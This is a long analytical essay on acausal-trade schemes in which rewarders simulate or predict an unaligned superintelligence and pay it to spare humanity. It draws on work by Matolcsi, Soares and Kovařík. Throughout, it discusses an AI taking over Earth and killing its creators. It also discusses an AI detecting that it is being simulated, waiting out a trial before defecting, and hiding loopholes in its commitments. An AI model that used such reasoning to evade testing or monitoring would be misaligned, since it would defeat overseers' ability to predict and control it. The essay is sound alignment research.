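In the trust game, Alice always trusts an AI that cooperates, and trusts one that defects only when she doesn't simulate it. Her discrimination therefore equals the fraction of the time that she simulates the AI, which is five-sixths. Matolcsi's rewarders need a discrimination of only a little over 0.1 if the measures are equal, so they could simulate slightly more than a tenth of the AIs and reward only those that spare their creators in the simulation. This assumes that an AI can't tell whether it is one of those chosen for simulation.

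Unlike Alice, who benefits from trusting the AI once she knows it will cooperate, the rewarders gain nothing by rewarding an AI once they know it spares its creators. They already have what they wanted and would only lose planets. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes the best reply, so in their model the rewarders would keep the planets, and an AI that foresaw this would take the Earth. Simulating the AI doesn't make the rewarders trustworthy. They need some other reason to reward it, such as a promise they mean to keep, and the AI has to predict that they will act on that reason. If the AI tried to predict this by simulating them in turn, each side could end up simulating the other without end.

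### AIs that leave the choice to chance

The 2023 model assumes that a simulation also reveals the result of any random choice the AI makes. This is unrealistic if the AI can toss a quantum coin, because the coin in the simulation may land differently from the real one. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers a simulator that learns only the probability of each choice.

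Their trust game has slightly different stakes. Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if his robot cooperates, and she loses $100,000 to him if it defects. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000. Bob can do better with a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than with one that always cooperates, since Alice won't walk away over a 1% risk. He can lower the rate to 85%, where her expected gain just covers the fee. But she has already spent the fee by the time she decides, so he can go down to about 83%, where trusting him is worth nothing to her on average. Alice foresees this, so the only stable outcome is that she walks away without paying for the simulation.

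More generally, this kind of simulation never produces a better outcome for both players if the simulated player can see the simulator's move before acting. It can help if the simulator can trust partially. Suppose Alice can also place her money in a safer arrangement, where she and Bob each gain $10,000 from cooperation and she loses only $25,000 to defection. She then prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88%. Bob earns less from partial trust, so he has a reason to keep the robot's cooperation rate at that level, and Alice keeps enough profit to justify a small simulation fee. Hidden randomness can even be an advantage. In the password example, a simulator that learns only the odds can't discover a randomly generated password, so the partners can do business.

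Soares suggests that an AI might respond to an offer from distant rewarders much like Bob. It could toss quantum coins and leave people alive in only a tiny share of branches. This would make sense if the rewarders gave the full ten planets to any AI whose chance of sparing people was above some minimum, because the AI would then aim for that minimum.

Rewarders can avoid this by dividing the planets among copies and rewarding each copy for what it does. On average, an AI that spares people with probability x then gains 10x planets per copy and gives up x planets in its own world. With equal measures and one copy for each real AI, its net gain is 9x, which is largest when it always spares them. The rewarders don't have to work out x. Matolcsi's plan already works this way, since it rewards each simulated AI for what it does and doesn't require any particular probability of sparing people.

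### AIs that recognise a simulation

If a copy can tell it is a copy, its behavior no longer shows what the real AI does. An AI that can tell it is real also has less reason to behave well, at least if it reasons causally. The 2023 paper lists this among the main limitations of simulation and predicts that the problem will grow as AIs become more capable.

In their 2024 paper on joint simulation, Kovarik and colleagues distinguish whether an undetectable simulation is possible in principle from whether anyone could build one. They see no obstacle in principle, because an AI perceives its surroundings only through a stream of bits, and a simulator can supply the same stream. The practical difficulty depends on how much the AI interacts with the world. If two donors each submit a program that chooses how much to give to charity, and a third person runs the programs on her own computer, neither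 program can tell a rehearsal from the real decision. If the programs also have to send the money from the donors' online bank accounts, she must build a convincing copy of the bank. They suggest asking whether some agent is both advanced enough for the task and simple enough to deceive.

Taking over the world involves much more interaction than a bank transfer. Matolcsi is still confident that simulators could fool the AI, because they could interfere with its sensors and even its thoughts. The AI also can't know what kinds of computer exist outside its world, where the laws of physics may be different. Soares thinks a superintelligence would be hard to fool unless the simulators intercepted many of its internal checks, and that doing so would strain the trade itself. It would also make the forecast less reliable, because a copy whose thoughts have been edited may not match any AI in a failed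 world.

Matolcsi's other defence is his rule against testing for a simulation. An AI fails if, before it has bound itself, it builds successors smart enough to see through the deception or begins to colonise space on a large scale, which would force the simulators to create a much bigger world. It also fails if it runs experiments designed to take a lot of computing power to simulate. The rule makes the rewarders' task easier, but a real AI suffers no penalty in its own world for breaking it, and complies only because a copy that reasoned the same way would lose the reward.

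After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares described how the rewarders could avoid faking a world. They could look for real species in their own region of space that were about to launch a dangerous AI, and use those as their sample. He added that they wouldn't need to hide, since they could offer to buy the creators' lives from the AI. Matolcsi would still run some simulations, because otherwise an AI that had explored its surroundings and found no friendly aliens could conclude that the offer didn't apply to it.

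A flawed simulation may still be good enough. Suppose an AI spares people only if it notices something wrong with its world, and never mistakes the real world for a fake. If it notices a flaw in 60% of simulations, it collects the reward in those and still takes the real Earth. An AI that always spares people collects the reward every time, so the discrimination between the two policies is 0.4, well above the required 0.1. Always sparing people is the better policy until the AI can recognise nine simulations in ten. The same threshold applies to a causal reasoner that has looked for flaws and found none, provided that the rewarders run one copy for each real AI.

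An AI that is willing to wait is harder to deal with. A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that an AI could leave people alive until it could run powerful simulations of its own, decide then whether the trade was worthwhile, and kill them if it wasn't. Another replied that keeping people alive hinders the AI mostly before that point, while it is still growing. Even so, the AI would gain something by taking the Earth afterwards. A trial that ends after ten years can't distinguish an AI that would wait eleven from one that would spare people for good, and a longer trial requires a larger simulated world. The rewarders can exclude an AI that openly refuses to bind itself, but to catch one whose commitment contains a loophole, they have to find the loophole in its code.

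## Predicting the AI without running it, and the limits of computation

Running a copy of an AI shows the rewarders what it does for a few years, but they want to know whether it will spare its creators for a billion years. They have to analyse its code to predict what it will do in the remaining time. They may even prefer to rely on analysis alone, because a running copy might be conscious. Analysis works only if they can work out the AI's policy from its code. Several writers have used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can predict a superintelligence in this way.

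### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The oldest of these limits concerns whether a program ever stops. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can determine this correctly for every program and every input. If such a procedure, H, existed, a programmer could write a program, D, that takes the text of any program as input and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then runs forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H's output says, so H is wrong about D.

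In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Eventually binding itself to spare its creators is such a property. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program has this property. For any program T, we could build an AI that first runs T and then acts exactly like some AI that does bind itself. The new AI would bind itself if T stops and not otherwise, so the checker's answer would reveal whether T stops, which no method can do for every T.

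In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to harm. They imagine a program that runs an arbitrary computation in isolation, then harms people if the computation halts. Anyone who could always foresee harm could therefore solve the halting problem. To extend this result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, includes every input such a program could have. They conclude that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will be contained, because that would require foreseeing harm in every case.

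### One program instead of every program

These theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but not a correct answer about a particular one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The rewarders want to know about one AI, or a limited number of them, and may find a proof for each.

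CSER also questioned the assumption about superintelligence. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program step by step, but people choose what to compute for reasons. An AI that can run any program likewise has no need to run arbitrary ones, and no obvious reason to let the fate of the Earth depend on whether some unrelated computation stops. CSER thinks that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. It doesn't promise that advanced AIs will be easy to predict in practice. It suggests that engineers write more transparent programs, but the rewarders can't choose how people in a failed world write their programs.

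A deadline removes the halting problem. If the rewarders want to know whether an AI binds itself within ten years of taking power, they can follow its program through as many steps as it could execute in ten years. If it hasn't bound itself by then, the answer is no, whether or not the program would ever have stopped. Limited memory has a similar effect, because a computer with b bits of memory has only 2ᵇ possible states. Without new input, it either stops within that many steps or returns to an earlier state and loops forever. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) recommend that designers build this kind of limit into an AI so that it always reaches a final state.

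Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, thinks that computation theory rules out a safety guarantee for general AI, but he accepts that an exhaustive search can establish how one fixed, finite system behaves. He shows that no algorithm can establish whether a property holds in every possible finite system, but the rewarders don't need to know that much about a young AI.

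The rewarders also don't need to be right every time. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice, the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That could be fatal for a guard who must never release a dangerous AI. But at equal measures, Matolcsi's offer needs a discrimination of only a little over 0.1, so it would still be worth taking if the rewarders misjudged almost 45% of the AIs that spare their creators and almost 45% of those that don't.

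### Computations without a shortcut

A question with a definite answer may still take too long to answer. According to the time hierarchy theorem, a computer with more time can solve problems that it can't solve with substantially less. One of these problems is predicting what an arbitrary program will do within a set number of steps. Scott Aaronson gives an example in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). A single program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps on an input of length n, but no program that takes significantly fewer than n² steps can simulate them all. For an input a million symbols long, n^2.0001 is only about 0.14% more than n².

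This too is a limit on methods that must work for every program, and many programs have shortcuts. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to n takes about n steps, but multiplying n by n + 1 and halving the result gives the same total at once. Gumbau Mezquita puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁴, so working backwards from every final position is possible in principle but beyond any real computer. Yet anyone who knows the game can see that a king and queen will normally beat a lone king. We can't tell from the theorem whether an AI's decision about the Earth would have a similar shortcut.

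The rewarders may not need a shortcut. Aaronson points out that Alice needs only a bit more computing power than Bob to predict him, so he looks for obstacles to prediction in physics, where Alice may be unable to gather enough information about Bob. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses, so rewarders who control many stars could devote just one to their forecast and still compute vastly more than a young AI running on human-built machines. They could follow every step of its reasoning, although that might amount to running a copy of it. If they want to avoid creating its experiences, they need a method that skips most of those steps, and the time hierarchy theorem does not guarantee that one exists.

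### An AI that does the opposite

A contrarian AI is the counterpart of the program D in the proof of the halting problem. It works out what the rewarders will predict and does the opposite. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person, or a suitable robot, could always defeat a prediction in this way, however much the predictor knew and could calculate.

Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, designed a physical example of a limit on prediction. A photon enters an optical device and leaves through one of two exits. Before the photon leaves, a controller runs a predictor on a full description of the experiment, including the controller itself, and then adjusts the device to send the photon through the exit that wasn't predicted. This defeats any deterministic predictor that finishes by a known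 deadline, but only if the controller has enough time to run the predictor and the forecast reaches the device during the same run. Wani and colleagues suggest that engineers who need reliable predictions should prevent the forecast from reaching the system during the run it predicts.

In acausal trade, the rewarders can't send their forecast to the AI, which makes it harder for the AI to learn the forecast and do the opposite. The AI has to compute the forecast itself, so it must know the rewarders' method and have time to run it. If the rewarders use 10⁴⁰ steps and the AI can execute only 10³⁰ before it has to choose, it can't learn the forecast by running their method, so it can't reliably do the opposite. If they used only 10²⁹ steps, the AI could run their method and defy the forecast.

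Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on human unpredictability* (online edition 2009), make a similar reply to Scriven. His argument requires that both the predictor and the person avoiding prediction can finish their calculations. But if the predictor works by following every step of the avoider's reasoning, it needs at least as many steps as the avoider, while the avoider needs all of the predictor's steps and a few more to reverse the answer. They can't both finish, and the one with more computing power has the advantage.

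This makes a shortcut risky for the rewarders. If they found a way to forecast the AI's choice in 10²⁰ steps, an AI that knew the method could run it too and do the opposite. They would have to recognise contrarian AIs by their code and use a slower method on them, which is logically possible. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, David Wolpert (2017) proves that every predicting device has something it can't predict, but adds that a second device may be able to predict it.

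An AI also has little reason to be a contrarian. It would like the rewarders to predict that it will spare its creators, so that it could collect the reward and still take the planet. An AI with this plan takes the planet whatever the rewarders predict, so rewarders who predict this will be right. To make every prediction false, the AI must also spare its creators when the rewarders predict that it won't, giving up the planet for no reward. Only an AI that valued defying predictions for its own sake would do this. Nelson's AI that refuses to be manipulated by rewards is not a contrarian, since it can ignore the offer, and the rewarders can easily predict that.

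### Foreseeing the outcome but not the moves

In another argument for unpredictability, Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues that people can't consistently predict the specific actions of an AI smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. The short proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is that anyone who could accurately predict the AI's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart. The argument allows for statistical predictions that are better than chance. It is also weak against rewarders who have superintelligences of their own. And predicting one decision doesn't make anyone as smart as the AI, just as a chess novice who foresees that a champion will recapture a queen may still lose the game.

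Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about the more hopeful side of this problem under the names "belief in intelligence" and "Vingean uncertainty", the latter after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster can only guess at the best move, and would make the same guess for either of them, but can confidently expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city can't predict each turn, but knows where the journey will end. The outcome is predictable in both cases because someone is choosing the steps to reach a known goal.

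Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* develops the chess example with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue chooses its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer makes the same forecast of each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If RandomBlue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder, but if Deep Blue makes one, it is probably better than the observer realized.

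In this way, rewarders can foresee that a capable AI will get much of what it wants. For an AI that wants paperclips, sparing its creators is only a move toward that outcome, like a gambit in which a chess player gives up a pawn for a later advantage. An observer who knows only that Deep Blue wants to win can't tell whether it will play a gambit. But if the sacrifice leads to checkmate in two moves, the observer can see that it is the best move and expect Deep Blue to make it. Arbital acknowledges that in a simple, closed situation, an observer may already know the best play, in which case greater skill doesn't make a player less predictable.

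Rewarders can try to create such a situation by offering so much that sparing people is plainly the best choice. But the AI may see an option they have missed, such as keeping only brain scans or writing a promise with a hidden exception. The rewarders can therefore be more confident that a capable AI will find a way to collect the reward while giving up little than that it will leave people alive and free.

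They also can't list all its options in advance. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, says that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. An AI that has taken control of a planet has no comparable limit. Rewarders with their own superintelligences could imagine far more of its options than people can, but might still miss some.

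### Reducing the choice to a few features

The strongest argument that rewarders could feasibly predict the AI is that they need to answer only one question, whether it would spare the Earth, and a few of its features may be enough to answer it. The AI's goals determine how much the Earth and the reward are worth to it, and its decision theory determines whether it counts a benefit that its act doesn't cause. If rewarders could read these features from its code, they could work out whether sparing the Earth is worthwhile by the AI's standards, without predicting the rest of its thinking.

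The rewarders can make an AI's policy easier to predict by offering a larger reward. Suppose AIs of a certain kind will spare their creators if they estimate that the reward is worth more than what they give up. Their estimates of the ratio of the reward's value to the value of what they give up vary around the correct figure, and about two-thirds fall within a factor of ten of it. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve and the reward is worth twice what the AIs give up, about 62% of them will spare their creators. If it is worth a hundred times as much, about 98% will. The larger reward leaves more room for errors in the AIs' reasoning, so the rewarders need to know less about those errors.

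Aaronson argues that a single choice may be as hard to predict as a whole mind. In Newcomb's problem, a person could decide whether to take the thousand dollars by counting the letters in a childhood friend's name. Since the decision could depend on anything the person remembers, he thinks a reliable predictor would have to contain a full copy of that person. He calls the problem "you-complete" because anyone who could solve it could predict everything else about the person. The argument is strongest against a predictor who must be right about everyone, since most people have no reason to decide by counting letters. An AI that wants paperclips likewise has no reason to choose between one planet and ten that way.

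A forecaster who can accept frequent errors needs much less than a full copy of the agent. Aaronson wrote a program that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked and tried to guess the next key. It looked only for simple patterns in their earlier choices and was right about 70% of the time. If it was equally accurate for both keys, its discrimination was 0.4, four times the minimum for Matolcsi's offer at equal measures. The rewarders would have less evidence, however. The program had a long record of the same person making the same choice, but an AI takes over its world only once, and its earlier decisions may be a poor guide to that one.

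### When details of the reasoning matter

Small differences can also grow until they change the result. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives an example. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as a disk, so nobody can predict the ball's path beyond that point. If an AI's reasoning is this sensitive to small differences, a slight error in the rewarders' model of it could reverse their forecast.

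Suppose the AI reaches its decision through n yes-or-no steps, the rewarders independently misjudge each step with probability e, and every mistake reverses the final answer. An even number of mistakes cancels out, so the discrimination is (1 − 2e)ⁿ. With a 5% chance of error at each step, discrimination is about 0.12 after 20 steps, barely enough for Matolcsi's offer at equal measures. After 50 steps it is about 0.005, which is too little for an offer of ten planets but far more than the 10⁻¹⁵ needed if the AI would lose only a planet and the reward is a millionth of a universe.

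Good reasoning is usually less fragile than this, just as a driver who misses a turn can take another road and still reach the airport. If there is a correct answer to whether sparing people serves the AI's goals, a capable AI should notice many of its own mistakes and still arrive at that answer. The rewarders could then predict the decision by finding the answer themselves. They would do much worse if the decision depended on something that intelligence doesn't settle, such as whether to reason causally or evidentially, or how much probability to give to worlds the AI can't observe.

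Matolcsi is unsure how such an AI would think. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he imagines one that refuses to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it has never seen. He guesses that an AI with this attitude wouldn't be able to take over the world, but notes that some politically shrewd people would never take a simulation argument seriously. If he is right about those people, the rewarders can't infer the AI's attitude from its success. They would need to find it in the AI's code or training.

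### Whether a later self keeps the promise

A correct forecast of a young AI's choice may not hold for its successors. Once the AI grows too large for the rewarders to follow its thoughts, they have to rely on the promise it wrote into its own code while it was young.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that nobody can verify such a promise for a general AI that keeps changing itself. He describes self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. For a certain class of these rules, he proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. He then concludes that even if a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be. This doesn't follow, and his own example contradicts it. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the next version gives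 no output for any input other than zero. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the next one will be unsafe.

Rice's theorem does support a narrower conclusion, that if an AI may replace itself with any program, no method can tell in every case whether the replacement will keep the promise. But the AI could refuse any successor not proven to keep it. It would sometimes reject a capable successor that would have spared people, because it couldn't find a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards restrictions like this as unavoidable sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. An AI that expected a large enough reward could accept these sacrifices.

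A young AI might prove that its smarter successor will check, before each action, that the action leaves people alive and free, even if it can't predict what those actions will be. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers knew from the way it searched for moves that it would try to win, although they couldn't foresee which moves it would play. The rewarders could check the proof with much less work than it took to find. They would still have to judge whether the guarantee means what they want. For example, a rule against harming humans wouldn't protect people with artificial organs if a later version of the AI no longer counted them as human.

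Even small risks add up over a billion years. If the AI redesigns itself a thousand times and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the promise each time, the promise has about a 37% chance of surviving. For a 90% chance, the risk at each redesign must be about one in 10,000.

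## Working out which AIs arise and what they want

Rewarders who could predict any given AI would still have to know which AIs to consider, and Soares doubts that they could find out. In a comment that Matolcsi quotes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he points out that AIs in different failed worlds would want different things. If humanity survives in 1% of its branches, an AI that wants paperclips may rule another 1%, an AI that wants giant gold obelisks another 1%, and so on for many other goals. The survivors would struggle to work out what had killed their counterparts, and they would have many different AIs to reward.

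One commenter estimated how many AIs the list would contain. Suppose it takes 100 bits, the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, to specify which superintelligence a failed Earth produced. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰. Giving each AI ten planets would take 10³¹ planets. If the reachable universe holds 10²¹ stars, Ord's minimum, and each star has ten planets, the rewarders have 10²² planets, one for every billion they need. The commenter concluded that any AI would think a reward very unlikely and take the Earth.

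### Paying AIs at random

Matolcsi replied that no single civilisation has to reward every possible AI. In each branch where people succeed, they could use a quantum random number generator to choose one possible AI and trade only with that one. The choice differs between branches, so every kind of AI has a trading partner somewhere. If a kind of AI arises in one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the branches where people fail, people reward it in about one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the branches where they succeed.

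The accuracy condition can be rewritten for many types of AI. Let P_i be the share of failed worlds in which type i arises, and Q_i the share of surviving worlds in which the rewarders pay type i if it spares its creators. As before, the AI gives up a share c of its universe and the rewarders pay a share R of theirs. If failed and surviving worlds have equal measure, and all AIs of a type decide alike, type i gains by sparing people when

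Q_i × R > P_i × c

When Q_i equals P_i, they cancel, leaving R > c. With a thousand equally common types and a reward of ten planets, each type receives on average a hundredth of a planet per surviving world. Each type rules only one failed world in a thousand and gives up one planet there, so it loses on average a thousandth of a planet per failed world. With 2¹⁰⁰ types, both averages are far smaller, but the ratio is still ten to one.

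Matolcsi expects the rewarders to draw their sample by simulating how such AIs come to exist. More common types would then come up more often, so the rewarders don't have to list the types or estimate how common each one is.

Matolcsi said he was somewhat worried that he had this argument wrong, because acausal reasoning is hard. If so, he would fall back on his original proposal, in which a young AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation. He thought Soares's objection didn't apply to that version. But an AI may well know what it wants. If the rewarders simulated only AIs that wanted corkscrews, an AI that wanted paperclips could conclude that its world was real. The simulated AIs therefore need roughly the same mix of goals as the real ones.

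According to Greenblatt, Matolcsi's reply works even if the other branches don't exist, as long as the AI reasons updatelessly and starts from reasonable probabilities. For such an AI, it is enough that the wheel might have selected it. Another commenter suggested that the rewarders could average over possible AIs instead of drawing one.

A third commenter compared the scheme to resurrecting the dead from random files. Someone who tries to recreate a lost friend by generating a random file will almost certainly describe somebody else. But if people in a vast number of branches all try this, the person one of them describes may be the friend another has lost, and together they bring back everyone. Similarly, a wrong model of one AI would be the right model of another. This holds only for models that match something real, though, and most random files describe nobody who ever lived.

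### How much waste the exchange can bear

Rewarders who sample from AIs that merely seem plausible will use part of their budget on types that never arise. This lowers Q_i relative to P_i, and each halving adds one surplus bit. With s surplus bits, type i still gains by sparing people if 2ˢ is less than R/c, or equivalently if s is less than log₂(R/c).

For Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one, the limit is 3.3 bits. At that limit, the rewarders draw nine imaginary AIs for every real one, and the offer just breaks even. In Greenblatt's figures, the rewarders give a millionth of a universe and the AI gives up one part in 100 million of its own, so the limit is 6.6 bits, or 99 imaginary AIs for every real one. If the rewarders gave their whole universe to an AI that lost one part in 100 million, the limit would be 26.6 bits. The table also includes the case in which the AI gives up only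 the Earth, which it values as highly as a star, or one part in 10²¹ of its universe.

| Payment | What the AI gives up | Surplus bits allowed at equal measures | Surplus bits allowed if the rewarders have a billionth of the AIs' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten planets | One planet | 3.3 | None |
| A millionth of a universe | One part in 100 million | 6.6 | None |
| A whole universe | One part in 100 million | 26.6 | None |
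| A millionth of a universe | One star | 49.8 | 19.9 |
| A whole universe | One star | 69.8 | 39.9 |

"None" means the offer fails even if the rewarders sample perfectly. The figures also assume perfect discrimination. Every limit drops by one bit if discrimination falls to 0.5, and by 3.3 bits if it falls to 0.1.

Misjudging how common the real types are does less damage. If the rewarders give obelisk builders half the reward their frequency warrants, more is left for the other types. A type refuses only if its reward is too small by more than a factor of R/c, so a mistake about obelisk builders may lose the worlds they rule without affecting the rest.

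Some of Matolcsi's other ideas would make the sample less faithful. He suggests simulating civilisations that are less competent than ours, so that an AI would suspect that more competent ones exist outside. He also suggests placing some simulated Earths in smaller universes, so that the AI would hope for a share of a larger one. But if the rewarders simulated mostly less competent civilisations, an AI from a more competent one would have less reason to think it was simulated. An AI that could see a universe as large as ours would know that it wasn't in one of the small ones. Greenblatt doubts that the smaller universes would work quite as intended, because rewarders would still have to give up more resources to rescue people in worlds with more measure.

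### Soares's argument from entropy

Soares expected the surplus to be enormous. In his argument, the surplus is the difference between the entropy of the rewarders' guesses about failed worlds and the entropy of the failed worlds that physics produces. Entropy here means the average number of bits needed to pick out one item from a distribution.

Soares first asked who would do the guessing. Survivors who split off from a failed world at the last moment might have the exact code of the AI that destroyed it. But he argued that by the time people have that code, almost all of their branches are doomed, so these survivors have very little measure. Survivors whose history diverged long before have more measure, but they never saw the code. They also have trouble telling civilisations that lived and died from ones that never existed.

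In his example, one branch in a billion contains a far more competent civilisation that nearly always survives, while the others nearly always fail. The survivors toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of about a billion failed civilisations, and spend a millionth of their universe on rescuing it. If they could choose only among civilisations that really existed, this would be generous. With 10²¹ stars in a universe, each failed world would receive about a million stars on average.

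Soares doubted that distant agents could choose only real branches. He compared the real branches to thin, wiggly curves etched all over a disk. Drawing a plausible curve through a random point on the disk is easy, but picking only points that lie on the etched curves is much harder.

Soares gave a second comparison from physics. Suppose someone compressed a gas into one corner of a chamber and released it long ago. An observer who measures the pressure and temperature can easily describe a plausible arrangement of the molecules today. But if the molecules in that arrangement ran backwards, they would almost certainly not return to the corner. Starting from a plausible arrangement ten minutes earlier wouldn't help much, since the gas had already spread out by then. Similarly, rewarders who start their simulation from a plausible Earth in 1950 are using one that probably never existed. Soares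 thought they would have to start more or less from the Big Bang to match the real distribution.

His best guess was that distant survivors who devoted the resources of whole stars to the problem would still be more than 50 bits off, and he thought they could easily be 1,000 bits off. For survivors with a billionth of the measure, even 50 bits exceeds every limit in the table. An error of 1,000 bits would divide each reward by about 10³⁰¹, which is far more than the number of protons in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

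This argument is separate from Soares's earlier point about measure, that survivors who are 75 even-odds quantum events away from the failed worlds could barely buy them one star. Surplus bits measure how much of the payment misses its target, and they add to the bits lost to low measure. Survivors in one branch in a billion lose about 30 bits to low measure. Adding 50 surplus bits brings the total to 80, five past Soares's threshold, so their entire universe would buy about a thirtieth of a star.

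### Matching goals instead of histories

Soares counts many differences that don't affect the reward. Two failed Earths may differ in their weather, their presidents and the position of every molecule in the air, and still produce AIs that want paperclips. The rewarders can reward both AIs with the same paperclips. Their predictions need to match how often each goal occurs, but can be wrong about nearly everything else.

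Suppose that 1% of real AIs want paperclips and so do 1% of the AIs in the rewarders' simulations, even though none of the simulated histories happened outside the simulations. Q_i and P_i are then equal for AIs that want paperclips. If a real AI decides as the simulated ones do, the surplus is zero even when the simulated histories are 1,000 bits off. Soares's argument would hold in full only if each AI wanted something specific to its own history, such as statues of its own programmers.

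Matolcsi challenged the argument from the AI's side, asking how a young AI could know which histories are real if a mature civilisation with superintelligent help can't work it out. He imagined a universe with only two AIs, one real and one simulated. One wants paperclips and the other corkscrews, and their worlds differ in many ways. God tells both that the simulated one will receive ten real planets if it gives up one simulated planet, and that the real one will get nothing for giving up a planet. Neither can tell which it is, so Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet, even though the simulators had never copied the real AI.

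Soares replied that the thought experiment is misleading because God tells each AI that there are only two candidates. A real AI would have to work out the odds for itself. If it gives its world a probability p of being real, and the simulators are choosing among 2ᴺ equally plausible worlds, its probability of being in a simulation of exactly this world is about p divided by 2ᴺ. The simulators would have to run an exponentially large number of worlds to make up for this, and they wouldn't have the resources to reward all those AIs.

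Matolcsi thought the AI should apply the same penalty to the possibility that it is simulated and the possibility that it is real. Suppose evolved life succeeds in half of all branches, and each success runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. An AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being simulated, because there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its creators have two eyes. Unless the AI knows which facts are typical of real worlds, each fact is as surprising in a simulation as in the real world, so the probability stays at two-thirds.

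That calculation gives the AI's chance of being simulated, but its incentive also depends on what the simulated AIs want. In the universe with two AIs, the real one gives up a planet of paperclips, and the only payment is in corkscrews. An AI that wants paperclips has nothing to gain if it knows that the simulators chose an AI with a different goal. If the simulated AI is equally likely to have either goal, both AIs have a reason to accept.

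### What Soares conceded

Neither could persuade the other, so Matolcsi offered a $100 bet, to be settled by judges. Soares accepted. While they were drafting the terms in private, he changed his mind and posted a retraction in the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, calling his argument that simulators couldn't concentrate on sufficiently real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect".

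One reason he gave is that the simulations rewarders run take place in a branch with plenty of measure, so the simulated AIs are no less real even if the rewarders are extremely unsure which AIs are real. Another is that rewarders could use real species in their own region of space as their sample, and then they wouldn't have to guess which histories are possible.

Soares also accepted that the exchange can work even when the rewarders' guesses have far too much entropy. The AIs must find the simulations convincing and be unable to predict any difference between what real and simulated AIs want. AIs that accept the offer then together end up with more of reality than AIs that refuse, and each can expect a share of the gain. The rewarders don't have to reproduce any real history to meet the condition about goals.

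The retraction didn't satisfy one commenter, who pointed out that most of the worlds the rewarders consider plausible exist nowhere in the quantum multiverse. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would know which worlds physics produces. If it were in a simulation, it would expect to find itself in one of the many plausible worlds that physics doesn't produce. If it instead found itself in a world that physics does produce and that no simulator had picked, it would correctly conclude that its world was real.

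The commenter conceded that the objection requires telling a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited reasoner can do. A young AI running on human-built computers is a very limited reasoner. Its successors may be much less limited, but under Matolcsi's plan the AI will already have bound itself and them. Soares agreed, based on the entropy argument, that a superintelligence is hard to fool in practice, but he thought this hardly mattered because rewarders could still deal with AIs in their own region.

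### Buying the creators from a nearby AI

Soares still thinks the scheme reduces to what he calls sale to local aliens. Rewarders watching real species can approach an AI that has already taken power and ask whether it saved a copy of its creators. They buy the copy for one star and give the creators another star. In a simulation, they would have paid the AI two stars for leaving one to its creators, so everyone ends up with the same amount either way.

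A buyer who meets an AI can ask what it wants instead of guessing its goals. This is no longer acausal trade, because the two sides communicate. The AI must still make one prediction, because it has to decide whether to keep brain scans long before any buyer arrives. Even if the nearest expanding civilisation is 100 million light years away, storing a few billion scans until it arrives should be a small task for an AI that controls many stars.

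However, this exchange may not give people what they hoped for, because an AI that expects to sell brain scans has no need to leave anyone alive on Earth. Soares also expects the results to be weird rather than nice, because some buyers would want human minds for alien purposes. He suspects that the kind buyers would mostly act out of kindness, without asking whether humans would have done the same for them. But he withdrew his earlier suggestion that almost none of these buyers would act under an acausal agreement.

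### Paying an AI whose goals are only roughly known

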